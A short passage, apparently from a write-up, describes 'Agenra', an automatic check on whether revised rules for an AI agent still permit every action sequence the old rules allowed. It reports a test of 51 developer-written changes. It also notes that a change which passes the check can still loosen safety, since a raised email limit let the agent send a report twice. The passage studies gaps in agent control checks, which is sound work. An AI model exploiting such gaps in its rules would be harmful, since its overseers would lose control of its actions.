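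*Agenra* describes this problem with deletions instead of payments, and offers an automatic check. The check looks for a proof that every sequence of actions the old rules allowed will still work under the new ones. In a test with 51 changes that the developers wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. But passing the check doesn't show that the new rules are safe. When the developers raised the limit on sending the report from one email to two, every old sequence still worked, but the agent could now send the report twice.
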